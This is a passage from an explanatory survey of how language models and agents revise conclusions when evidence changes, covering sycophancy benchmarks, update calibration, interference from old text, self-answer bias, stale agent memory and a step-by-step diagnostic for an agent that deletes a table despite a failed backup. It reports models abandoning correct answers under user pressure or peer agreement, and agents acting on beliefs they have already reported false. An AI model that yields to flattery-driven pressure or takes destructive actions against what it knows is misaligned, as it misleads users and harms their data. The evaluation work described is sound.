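| Weak counterevidence | The job took slightly longer than usual | Keep the conclusion, perhaps with a little less confidence |
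| Unreliable source | An alert reports a failure, but it does so almost every night | Keep the conclusion |
| Repeated old fact | Someone mentions again that the job started late, which the agent has already considered | Leave confidence where it was |

DERELAB's irrelevant updates cover one of these conditions. The bare objection has to be written carefully, because the same words would be evidence if they came from the engineer who runs the storage system. *Pander Score* (2026) describes three precautions: choosing questions on which users are unlikely to know anything the model doesn't, writing prompts that add no evidence, and filtering out prompts that add some by accident.

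For an unreliable source, the test has to state how unreliable it is. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses stated reliabilities of 20, 50 and 90 per cent. On a question with four options, even the 50 per cent source provides some evidence, since a random guess would be right only 25 per cent of the time. *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating* combines a report's stated confidence $c$ with its source's reliability $r$ to get an effective accuracy of

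$$0.5+(c-0.5)\,r.$$

A report with 90 per cent confidence from a source with reliability 0.2 has an effective accuracy of 58 per cent, only slightly better than a coin toss.

Models also change their answers when nobody objects. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) deleted the objection from each conversation, kept the request to answer again, and reran it. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 still changed its answer up to 26 per cent of the time on longer arithmetic problems. An evaluator who skipped this control would attribute those changes to the objection.

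### Giving way without evidence

According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), Philippe Laban and colleagues found in 2023 that asking only "are you sure?" led ten models to change 46 per cent of their answers across seven tasks. A rate like this is little evidence of whether the retractions were justified. SycEval, a 2025 test, reported a sycophancy rate of about 58 per cent under rebuttal, but according to *PARROT* (2025), in most of those cases the model changed a wrong answer to a right one. *FIGS* (2026) criticises SycEval for counting any change of answer as sycophancy.

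In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured unjustified and justified retractions separately in four small open models. When a model answered correctly, a simulated user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When it answered wrongly, it received a note with evidence for the right answer. The table averages the results over four sets of questions.

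| Model | Abandons a right answer under pressure | Corrects a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrects it when the user presents the note as their own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Of the four models, Llama-3.2-3B is the best at correcting itself and the worst at holding a right answer, much like model A. Qwen3-8B corrects itself about ten percentage points less often but gives way to pressure far less. But a model that always adopted the latest answer suggested to it could score close to 100 per cent in every column, because the pressure always pointed to a wrong answer and the notes always supported the right one. To distinguish that habit from good judgement, the test would also need to include misleading evidence against right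 answers.

*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would abandon correct answers to multiple-choice questions when shown a coherent argument for a wrong option, with no suggestion that a user disagreed. With reasoning modes off, the share of right answers that models abandoned ranged from 17.5 per cent for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. The argument gave these models a reason to reconsider, so their mistake was to accept a bad argument. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4 per cent of its right answers, so a general reluctance to change its mind can't fully explain why it seldom responded correctly to real defeaters on DERELAB.

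Telling a model that it had written the argument in an earlier session raised the average flip rate by 7.1 points, and Qwen3.5-4B's by 18.7 points. An agent that rereads its own notes could be vulnerable to the same effect.

**Opinions and challenges.** Some models are swayed more by an opposing opinion, others by a challenge that offers no alternative answer. Huang and Zhang tested eleven recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, nine of them without visible reasoning, on 240 short moral scenarios. They measured how much more often each model changed its verdict when the prompt included an objection than when the objection was deleted. A fairly confident opposing opinion raised the rate by 38.1 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 13.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A mild challenge that named no alternative raised it by only 4.7 points for GPT-5-mini but 21.7 for Haiku. Across ten of the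 models, the rankings for opinions and challenges were almost unrelated, so testing only one kind of objection can lead to choosing the wrong model. Claude Opus 5 did not give way to either.

Uncertainty partly explains why Claude Sonnet 5 yields to an opposing opinion. On ten scenarios where its repeated answers were nearly evenly split, it changed its verdict 92 percentage points more often under the opposing opinion. That is a small sample, and the model had little to retract because it had no settled view on those scenarios. But it also changed its verdict 17.5 points more often on scenarios where it had given the same verdict all 21 times.

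An objection without evidence can still lead to a justified retraction if it prompts the model to find its own mistake. On Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems, the opposing opinion made Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandon wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones. Most of the polite objections raised the share of its replies that contained new written calculations from 15 per cent to between 70 and 91 per cent, and at least 84 per cent of those replies ended with the right answer. Haiku gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, and when it responded to the opposing opinion without showing any working, it switched 98 per cent of the time. An evaluator should therefore record whether an agent reread the log before it changed its mind.

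**Agreement among other models.** Agents increasingly get objections from other agents. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) told each of 23 open models that four others disagreed with it. The models switched to the group's wrong answer on 22.8 per cent of the general-knowledge questions they had answered correctly, 54.8 per cent of the hard science questions, and 71.0 per cent of the questions about obscure facts. Some of the original answers were lucky guesses. Among answers the models had kept after an objection from a single model, the rates fell to 14.7 per cent for general knowledge and 34.4 per cent for hard science.

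Four independent, competent peers would be good evidence, so some of this deference may have been reasonable, especially on obscure facts that a model can't check. The experiment also had the group give right answers to models that were wrong. On general-knowledge questions, a prompt asking models to reflect raised the share of right answers they kept by 7.9 points, but lowered the share of the group's corrections they accepted by 15.3 points. A test with only wrong peers would have made that prompt look like an improvement. Reasoning through the question raised both rates, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, in subjects where the models could usually work out the answer themselves.

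Several studies find that models are more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), pushback turned about 42 per cent of right answers wrong but only 12.5 to 14 per cent of wrong answers right. *Not One Belief* (2026) also found that empty challenges turned right answers wrong without correcting wrong ones. Part of this gap is expected, because a question usually has several wrong answers and one right one, and a model that answered wrongly may not know the right answer. The comparison shows that pushback lowers accuracy, but it doesn't show that models resist changing wrong answers.

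### Evidence of different strengths

A model that responds properly to evidence should change its estimate more when the evidence is stronger and hardly at all when the evidence adds nothing. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested this with 4,545 pairs of successive records from intensive-care patients. Qwen3-8B estimated the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They held the model's previous estimate fixed and altered the breathing measurements.

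| Strength of the change | Average effect of worsening measurements | Average effect of improving measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16.4 points | −11.7 points |
| Moderate | +30.9 points | −18.7 points |
| Strong | +45.2 points | −25.6 points |

Neutral information did not change the estimate, and repeated measurements moved it by only 0.74 points on average. The estimate moved in the right direction in at least 97 per cent of the worsening cases and 87 per cent of the improving ones.

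The model changed its risk estimates more after bad news than after good news. This is partly because a risk of 30 per cent can rise by 70 points but fall by only 30. When Zeng and Zhang divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction, the asymmetry disappeared for subtle changes but remained for moderate and strong ones. That may not be a mistake, because a sharp fall in a patient's oxygen could be stronger evidence for needing a ventilator than an equal rise is against it. The study has no correct figure against which to check each update.

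The evidence that the previous estimate distorted the next one is stronger. With the same measurements, raising the supplied estimate from 10 to 90 per cent raised the new one by 26.2 points. It is reasonable to give an earlier assessment some weight, because it can contain useful information. But when the model saw its own previous estimates, its error grew in 46 per cent of cases and shrank in 30 per cent. Average error also rose in all eight models that Zeng and Zhang tested this way. Moving its estimates in the right direction didn't make Qwen3-8B a good forecaster, because it was barely better than chance at ranking patients by risk.

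In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026), language models estimated the probability of a biological hypothesis as up to 16 experimental results arrived. A further experiment, which the models never saw, settled whether the hypothesis was true, which gave the researchers a way to check the size of the updates. Every model, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, on average raised its estimate after supporting results, lowered it after opposing ones and changed it little after inconclusive ones.

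Most of the updates were too large. Igoe and colleagues measured each one as a change in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and used a slope to express how much of that change the outcomes justified. A slope of 1 means that updates are the right size on average, and a lower slope means that the model overreacts. The slopes ranged from 0.13 for Qwen3-30B-A3B without reasoning to 0.89 for a version they had trained for the task, with the two commercial models in between. At 0.13, a model that moved from 50 to 80 per cent should have moved only to about 55. That model would treat weak counterevidence as a defeater far too often.

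**Premature revision.** The robotics benchmark from November 2026 includes cases where weak counterevidence should lower confidence without reversing the conclusion. In one, Qwen2.5-7B had good reason to believe that a piece of equipment was normal, but after a weak report to the contrary it switched to "anomalous" with a probability of 0.53, citing only the new report. In three of the formats used to present the evidence, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell to 20–25 per cent at the third report, where most scenarios introduce the difficult evidence, then recovered to 62–81 per cent at the fourth. A test that scored only the final belief would miss this drop, even though an agent might already have acted on the wrong belief. The four models tested had at most 12 billion parameters, so larger ones may do much better.

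*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports many more failures on redundant evidence than the clinical study did. The models had to list every rule or circuit fault still consistent with the evidence. Qwen3.5-9B failed on 47 per cent of the rule-finding items where the later evidence added nothing, and on 60 per cent of those with a correction. But an item counted as failed if the model made a mistake in any of several repeated runs. If a model fails one run in five and each item has five independent runs, its failure rate by this method is 67 per cent. The list also had to be exactly right, whereas a clinical estimate could shift by a point without much consequence.

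*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) applies a similar distinction to conversations spread over 10 to 50 sessions. The models tracked what a user believed, so the benchmark doesn't directly test whether a model retracts its own conclusions. One measure takes the share of sessions with new evidence in which the model changed its account of the user's beliefs, and subtracts the same share for sessions without new evidence. This is the subtraction that gave model A 30 points and model B 55. The scores, all from old models with access to earlier sessions, were 0.63 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.42 for GPT-4o and 0.19 for Llama-3 8B.

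Myakala and colleagues also report a trade-off between following real changes in the user's beliefs and resisting drift, but their drift score is hard to trust. The score compares the direction of the model's change with the direction of the user's. If the user's beliefs stayed the same, the formula gives a perfect score however far the model drifted.

### Whether models can revise at all

The clinical and scientific results suggest that language models can revise their conclusions in at least some cases. Even an 8-billion-parameter model revised its assessment in the right direction nearly every time its patient's measurements worsened. In *BayesBench* (2026), which tested seven models on evidence arriving over several turns, larger models accumulated evidence better and occasionally matched the exact Bayesian answer.

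These tests were easier than DERELAB in one respect, because the models gave probabilities. A model whose confidence in a backup correctly falls from 95 to 70 per cent passes a test of direction. The same model might still answer "yes" if asked for one word, and so fail DERELAB. Neither the clinical nor the scientific study tested whether a changed estimate led to a different action, so a model that did well in them might still schedule the deletion after lowering its confidence in the backup to 70 per cent.

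## Finding the cause of a failed retraction

An agent that leaves the deletion scheduled after the log shows a failed backup may have overlooked the log entry, trusted its own earlier remark, "backup confirmed", over the entry, or mistaken an old note for a current one. These faults all lead to the same wrong answer, so you can't tell from a test score which one occurred, but they need different repairs. Making the log entry more prominent, for instance, won't help an agent that read it correctly but trusted its own remark more.

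Researchers have tested four main explanations. Their evidence is causal where they changed only one suspected cause and the answer changed. Some of the evidence from inside models is only correlational. A measurement differs when the model fails, but this might be a side effect of the failure.

### Old text that competes with new text

A defeater doesn't erase what came before it, so the model reads the old statement and the new one together. Psychologists call it proactive interference when earlier material disrupts the recall of later material. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested models for it by giving them a long stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" and later "visual art: Basquiat", and asking for the last value in each category. Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of updates, and at first the wrong answers were mostly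 earlier values from the same category.

More updates also make the prompt longer, which could itself lower accuracy. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *When Context Changes* by filling some prompts with unrelated lines instead of old values. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect on those prompts but got worse as old values accumulated in prompts of the same length. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the variable in question. This is evidence that the old values cause the errors.

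Newer models make far fewer mistakes when a value is simply overwritten. With 256 old values in the prompt, GPT-4o returned an old one in 32 of 36 trials, while GPT-5 and Gemini made no mistakes. Guo and colleagues then wrote warehouse and software-release logs with 2,048 operations, in which each move depends on earlier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although nine of Opus's failures were replies that reached the length limit. Both models got all 40 right when the prompt stated the current state, so the difficulty was in reconstructing it from the log. Having to follow thousands of dependent moves may explain that difficulty as much as interference does.

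Telling a model to forget earlier updates does little to improve its accuracy. When Wang and Sun inserted "forget all the previous updates" for a category, accuracy after 100 updates rose by less than ten percentage points, and errors clustered around the values just before the instruction. It worked better to insert a fake exchange in which a user asked for the current values, an assistant answered, and the user started a new task. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well after 150 updates as it otherwise did after 30 to 45. However, this exchange makes a model discount everything before it, and an agent often still needs some of that information.

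**Is the new value lost?** Guo and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to identify the current value in conversations about a user's preferences. When a model answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current one an average probability of 84.8 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, so something other than losing the current value caused the wrong answers.

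The likely culprit is attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next word. In a simplified model, if the current value has attention score $s_c$ and the $k$ old values have scores $s_1,\dots,s_k$, the odds of selecting the current value over any old one are

$$\frac{e^{s_c/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}e^{s_j/T}},$$

where $T$ sets how strongly differences in score matter. Suppose the current value gets four times the weight of each old one. It then wins 80 per cent of the time against one old value but only 20 per cent of the time against sixteen. By the same arithmetic, several remarks that the backup is fine could outweigh one log entry that says otherwise.

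In Qwen2.5-7B, the old values' share of this attention was 19.4 percentage points higher on failures than on correct answers. That is a correlation, but an intervention provided causal evidence. Shifting attention from the old values to the current one corrected 678 of 711 old-value errors in Qwen2.5-3B and 395 of 467 in Llama-3.1-8B, and made almost no right answers wrong. A cruder version with a fixed adjustment corrected only 13 of 491 errors in Qwen2.5-14B. All these tests used small open models and direct questions about preferences, so they don't establish why GPT-5.6 Sol fails on a warehouse log.

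Mentioning an old value can lead a model to answer with it, even when the mention is explicitly labelled as historical. When Guo and colleagues moved such a mention closer to the question, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of old-value answers rose from 14.8 to 36.7 per cent. GPT-4o gave no old-value answers in either position. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), which covers 39 models, reports that more than 97 per cent of incorrect retrievals carried no sign of uncertainty.

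### The model's own earlier answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* that who wrote the old text also matters, so interference might not fully explain the effect of the agent's own old remark, "backup confirmed". They asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city, then gave them advice supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy. In half the trials the model could see its first answer, and in the other half "xx" replaced it.

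Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when that answer was hidden from it and 13.1 per cent when it was visible. When the advice opposed its answer, it changed 85.0 per cent of hidden answers and 39.2 per cent of visible ones. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them. The question and the advice were the same in both conditions, so this is causal evidence that seeing its answer makes a model more likely to keep it.

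The effect disappeared when the prompt credited the visible answer to a different model. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2 per cent of the time, compared with 31.3 per cent when the answer was hidden. Ordinary interference therefore doesn't explain the effect, because it should not depend on who gave the answer. The effect also isn't a reasonable use of the earlier answer as evidence, since another model's answer would be more independent and so deserve at least as much weight. Copying doesn't explain it either. On the easy question of which of two numbers is even, Gemma abandoned a wrong answer planted as its own 74.5 per cent of the time, but its real, correct answer only 8.8 per cent of the time.

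*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar bias in six open models, which were up to 26 per cent more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. This bias may also be why models in the study by Nikeghbal and colleagues accepted a bad argument more readily when told they had written it.

Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma, which holds on to its answer too firmly when it can see it, is too easily swayed when the answer is hidden. In the hidden condition, it reduced its confidence after opposing advice by 2.58 times as much as Bayes' theorem warranted, but weighted supporting advice about correctly. Advice with 50 per cent accuracy is uninformative on a two-option question, yet Gemma usually switched its answer when such advice opposed it, unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77. Gemma gave supporting advice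 no extra weight, which is another reason not to call the bias gap in DERELAB confirmation bias.

### Dates, labels and other surface signs

When two statements conflict, a model needs some way to decide which is current. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested which visible features models rely on to do this. They gave four of Alibaba's Qwen3 models (0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) 300 scenarios in which the model chose an action. In one scenario, a calendar tool lists a meeting in Room B, but a stored note lists it in Room A.

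Half the scenarios left out the tool, so the prompt contained only the outdated note. The models followed it 92 to 100 per cent of the time. This was a reasonable default because the prompt contained no evidence against the note, though Hu and Ramachandran call it over-trust. The scenarios with a tool are better evidence. In those, the smallest model followed a plain outdated note 19 per cent of the time and the others almost never did. When the note was made to look as current as possible, the smallest model followed it 63 per cent of the time and the largest always did.

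Hu and Ramachandran tested which features mattered by varying four of them independently, which gave sixteen versions of each scenario. The table shows how much each change added to the share of answers that followed the outdated note, averaged over all settings of the other three features.

| Change to the outdated note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the label that marks it as a note | +0.23 | +0.39 | +0.30 | +0.32 |
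| Date it later than the tool's entry | +0.26 | +0.15 | +0.52 | +0.56 |
| Give it an official-sounding source | +0.13 | +0.11 | +0.12 | +0.14 |
| Put it first instead of last | +0.22 | −0.01 | −0.14 | −0.11 |

The date had the largest effect on the two larger models. One day's difference was enough, and a longer gap added little. These models read the dates correctly when asked, so they weren't confused about which was later. They applied a sensible rule, that newer information replaces older, to a note with a misleading date. A person who found a note from today and a calendar entry from yesterday might well go to Room A. The scoring gives the tool priority over a newer note, so the result is better evidence that larger models rely on dates than that they reason badly about them.

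Putting the note first made the smallest model more likely to follow it and the two larger ones less likely. Among Meta's Llama models, position made no measurable difference to the 1-billion-parameter version, and the 3- and 8-billion versions were less likely to follow a note that came first. A rule about where to place updates may therefore not carry over from one model family to another.

When the outdated and current items were both present and unmarked, the four models chose correctly only 37 to 49 per cent of the time. Adding each item's source and time raised accuracy to 79 and 72 per cent for the two smaller models and to 90 and 95 per cent for the two larger ones. Removing the outdated item beforehand raised it to 95 per cent for the smallest model and 100 per cent for the rest, so these models could act on a fact once the retraction had been done for them. A written rule to prefer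 the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes lowered accuracy.

Hu and Ramachandran changed the note's features one at a time, so their study gives causal evidence about the effect of each feature. The comparison between model sizes is only correlational, because the four models also differ in their training. None had more than 8 billion parameters, so we can't tell from this study whether the effect of dates keeps growing in the much larger models that run most agents.

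### What the model's internal state supports

A model sometimes fails to retract a false statement even though it has the knowledge to reject it. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) collected wrong answers that three small models without a reasoning mode had the knowledge to reject. For example, a model might answer "Hillary Clinton" when asked to name a politician born in New York City, but give a different birthplace when asked directly where she was born. The models spontaneously retracted between 1.5 and 26 per cent of these wrong answers.

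Yang and Jia trained probes to separate true from false answers on other sets of questions, then applied them just after the models had given a wrong answer. The probes were poor at predicting whether the answer was correct but much better at predicting whether the model would retract it. In most of the failures, then, the model's internal state represented the answer as true, so the model was not detecting an error and failing to report it.

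Yang and Jia also tested whether that correlation is causal. They took the average difference between the internal states for true and false answers and added it to the model's state or subtracted it. Pushing towards "false" made the models retract more than 70 per cent of their answers, while pushing towards "true" almost eliminated retraction. The internal state therefore affects whether a model retracts, but this doesn't make the retraction justified. In one setting, Llama-3.1-8B took back 97 per cent of its wrong answers after the push towards "false", but about half of everything it took back was correct. The models also received no new evidence, so the experiment doesn't directly explain why a model ignores a log entry.

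When reasoning models write "wait" and check again, they usually aren't retracting a conclusion. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, examined three models with 32 billion parameters. Between 84 and 89 per cent of the reasoning traces contained only one distinct answer, which the models proposed about five to nine times. When the researchers pushed a model's internal state towards high confidence, it made about four fewer of these proposals, and when they pushed it towards low confidence, it made nearly five more. Accuracy changed little. This is causal evidence that internal confidence affects how long a model keeps checking, but not that it affects whether the model will abandon a wrong answer.

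**How much evidence an answer is worth.** Two models may give the same estimate and still differ in how easily new evidence moves it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, separated the content of a belief, meaning what it predicts now, from its weight, meaning how many new observations it is worth. They used coin tosses because the right answer is known. Starting with no view about the coin, someone who has seen $k$ heads in $n$ tosses should give the next toss a probability of heads of

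$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

After 32 heads in 64 tosses, the estimated probability of heads is 0.50. If only 4 of the next 16 tosses are heads, it should fall to 37/82, or about 0.45.

Li and colleagues presented the first 64 tosses as a list of outcomes or as a summary of the counts. Both contain the same evidence about the coin, so a model should weigh each as 64 observations. Nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters weighed the list as 20 to 53 observations and the summary as 9 to 151, and the larger models came no closer to 64. In the example, a model that treats the summary as 9 observations would drop to about 0.35, while one that treats it as 151 would drop only to about 0.48. An agent that replaces a log with a summary could therefore make its conclusion too easy or too hard to overturn, even if the conclusion stays the same.

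The experiment shows that the form of the evidence affects how far a model revises. Li and colleagues infer that models keep no running count and re-estimate the weight of the evidence from the text each time. Several results support this inference. When three of the models wrote out the counts while reasoning, they gave 64 observations the weight of 58 to 67, whether listed or summarized. In two 8-billion-parameter models, the researchers installed an estimate by altering the internal state. It largely vanished after 16 new tosses but survived a neutral passage of the same length. Qwen3.8-27B, however, kept such an estimate about as well as one based on real observations. Among commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon weighted both forms at close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list.

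### Checks that narrow down a failure

An evaluator can run a version of most of these experiments without access to the model's internals. The evaluator should save the exact input from the moment of failure and replay it with one change at a time, running each version several times. Each question should again go in a separate copy of the conversation. In the backup example, the log recorded a failure and the agent still scheduled the deletion.

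1. Check that the log entry was in the input. If a summary or a memory search had dropped it, the fault lies there, and the remaining checks aren't needed.
2. Replace the history with a short statement of the current facts, including the failed backup. If the agent still schedules the deletion, go to step 6. If it stops, the history caused the trouble.
3. Ask what the log records about last night's backup. A wrong answer means that the agent failed to notice the entry or picked out an older one. Then repeat the entry just before the decision. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes two useful controls, an irrelevant statement in the same format and a false one. If the irrelevant statement helps as much as the true one, the layout made the difference.
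4. Delete the agent's remark "backup confirmed", then put it back with another agent's name on it. If both changes fix the failure, the agent was favouring its own answer. If only the deletion does, the old text was competing with the new whoever wrote it.
5. Swap the dates, order and labels of the conflicting items. If the decision follows one of these, the agent was using it to judge which item was current.
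6. Ask whether a good copy of the table exists. An agent that correctly reports the failed backup but still answers yes has failed to infer the consequence. Adding "so there is no copy from last night" to the input should then fix its decision.
7. If the agent says that no good copy exists and schedules the deletion anyway, the failure is in acting. Check first whether the deletion came from a script or job that was already running, since the model may have had no chance to stop it.

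Asking an agent how sure it is would be a poor check. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to commit to its answer. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports that the confidence models wrote beside each reasoning step rarely reflected a mistake, but that the models did respond to marks of uncertainty inserted from outside. An agent may therefore respond to a warning that it would not have raised itself.

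Some failures occur at the last step. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes reasoning models that reach the right answer in their reasoning and then give a wrong one under pressure from a user. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with walls and a locked door. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and chose that direction anyway.

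The model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through its reasoning, and when the text announced a choice, the preference had usually settled hundreds of words earlier. The second half of a reasoning trace may therefore reveal little about why the agent acted as it did. But when Okcu and colleagues inserted reasoning from a different decision, the model's move followed it, which is causal evidence that the written reasoning affects the action. An evaluator can run the same test on an agent that fails at step 7 by inserting the reasoning from a run in which it cancelled the deletion. If the agent now cancels, the original reasoning caused the failure. If it still schedules the deletion, the fault occurs between the end of the reasoning and the action.

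## Testing agents whose stored memories are out of date

An agent that works across many sessions may never see a conclusion and its defeater together. Suppose an agent saves the note "customer table backed up nightly" in March. In May an engineer mentions, while asking about something else, that the company has closed its Dublin storage account, where those backups went. In June someone asks the agent to free up disk space. Whether it deletes the table depends on both the model and the software that manages the agent's memory.

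### Where a defeater can get lost

Most memory systems work in four steps. After a session, the system records the raw conversation, a list of extracted facts or a summary. It stores this record and may rewrite it later to save space. When a new request arrives, the system retrieves the entries that best match it, usually by similarity of meaning, and places them in the model's input. The model then uses them to answer or act. Some simpler systems skip the search and put the whole memory in the input.

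The system can fail to use the engineer's remark at any of these steps. It may not write the remark down, because nobody was discussing backups that day. It may drop the remark in a later rewrite. A search for "free up disk space" may find the note about the customer table and miss the remark about Dublin. Or the model may read both and follow the note.

A system can even record a retraction and then ignore it when searching its memory. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested several memory systems on facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. One of them, Graphiti, correctly marked 157 of 179 outdated facts as invalid when the newer fact arrived, but its default search ignored the marks. That search put the current version first for only 34.7 per cent of questions, compared with 83.3 per cent when valid entries were ranked first.

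In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of a memory system with ideal versions to find the faulty step. They asked the same questions with the system unchanged, then with a perfect search of the system's own store, then with the relevant passages taken straight from the original conversations. If an agent answered 40, 65 and 90 per cent of the questions correctly under these conditions, retrieval would account for 25 points of the loss, writing to memory for another 25, and the model's use of what it reads for the last 10.

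They also compared ten memory systems over 50 sessions. The table gives results for seven of them with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as the model.

| Memory system | Changed facts answered with an old value | Facts missing from memory at the end |
|---|---|---|
| MemoryOS | 85% | 0% |
| Plain retrieval from the raw conversations | 54% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 35% | 8% |
| Running summary | 13% | 56% |
| SimpleMem | 9% | 0% |
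| Notes the model manages itself | 6% | 9% |
| Consolidating memory | 4% | 97% |

The consolidating memory, which the model keeps rewriting, would come first in a test of changed facts alone, even though it had lost nearly everything else. With this model, SimpleMem avoided both outdated answers and this loss of other facts, but with the older GPT-4o-mini it gave old values 43 per cent of the time.

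These figures come from direct questions. When Zhu and colleagues instead set tasks that depended on a remembered fact, such as writing an email to "my gym", accuracy fell across the systems they tried. Most of the failed replies still looked complete.

### STALE

STALE, which Chao and colleagues released in May 2026, tests whether models drop an outdated memory that nobody has explicitly contradicted. It has 400 scenarios, each with a history of 50 conversations totaling roughly 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words). One conversation establishes a fact about the user, a later one undermines it, and the other 48 are unrelated.

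In half the scenarios the invalidation is direct, meaning both remarks concern the same thing. For example, a user who lives in Seattle might later mention setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half it is indirect. When the cyclist breaks a leg, the later remark is about their health, and the model has to infer what it means for their commute.

The model gets three separate questions about each scenario. For the cyclist, they would be roughly as follows:

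1. **Is the memory still valid?** The model is asked whether the user still cycles to work.
2. **Does the model reject a request that presupposes it?** Someone says that the user enjoys their daily ride and asks for a new scenic route for tomorrow.
3. **Does behaviour change unprompted?** The user has a meeting at the office tomorrow and asks for the best way to get there. A good answer takes the leg into account, although the question mentions neither the leg nor the bicycle.

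The table shows the percentage of replies that passed. LightMem and Mem0 are memory systems that ran with GPT-4o-mini, while the models in the other rows read the history itself.

| Model or system | Valid? (direct) | Valid? (knock-on) | Premise (direct) | Premise (knock-on) | Behaviour (direct) | Behaviour (knock-on) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
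| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 17.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro identified directly invalidated memories as out of date 92 per cent of the time, but rejected requests built on them only 30 per cent of the time. An evaluator who asked only the first question would conclude that the model retracts well. The gap between its scores on the first and third questions is smaller, but still 21 points for directly invalidated memories.

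The premise question is also the most disputable. A user's saying in June that they ride every day is some evidence that the leg has healed. Chao and colleagues reduced this problem by dating each question so that the new fact should still apply. A careful assistant would also at least mention the injury. But part of the low score may come from models deferring to the user, which is a different fault from failing to update a memory.

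Some of the knock-on verdicts are also debatable. In one example, a user who has grown used to the pace of life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The expected conclusion is that they no longer live in Portland, but they could be on holiday. "I'm not sure you're still in Portland" would be a good reply, and under the marking instructions an answer to the first question can pass by expressing doubt about the old fact. An answer that pleads ignorance fails, as does a vague answer to the behaviour question.

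Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, marked the replies. It agreed with human markers on 95.8 per cent of 240 replies. On the behaviour question, it rejected 7 of the 42 replies that people accepted and accepted none that people rejected, so the scores on that question are probably a little low.

### Reading the new evidence without using it

Chao and colleagues measured attention in two of the Qwen models to see what they used when answering. When processing the question, the models attended to both the old and new conversations much more than to neighbouring ones. Attention from the new conversation back to the old one was much weaker, so the measurements give little sign that the models reconciled the two before the question arrived. The models tended to answer the behaviour question correctly when they attended relatively more to the new conversation.

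The evidence is only correlational and comes from small samples, with at most 20 cases per group. But it agrees with experiments by Guo and colleagues, who corrected most old-value errors in two small models by shifting attention towards the current value.

LightMem's records show more directly whether it retrieved the new evidence. For the validity and premise questions, the 20 entries it retrieved included the new evidence in 77.5 per cent of cases. In those cases, the answer was still wrong 56.1 per cent of the time for the validity question and 99.0 per cent for the premise question. For the behaviour question, LightMem retrieved the new evidence in 67.8 per cent of cases, and 78.6 per cent of those answers failed.

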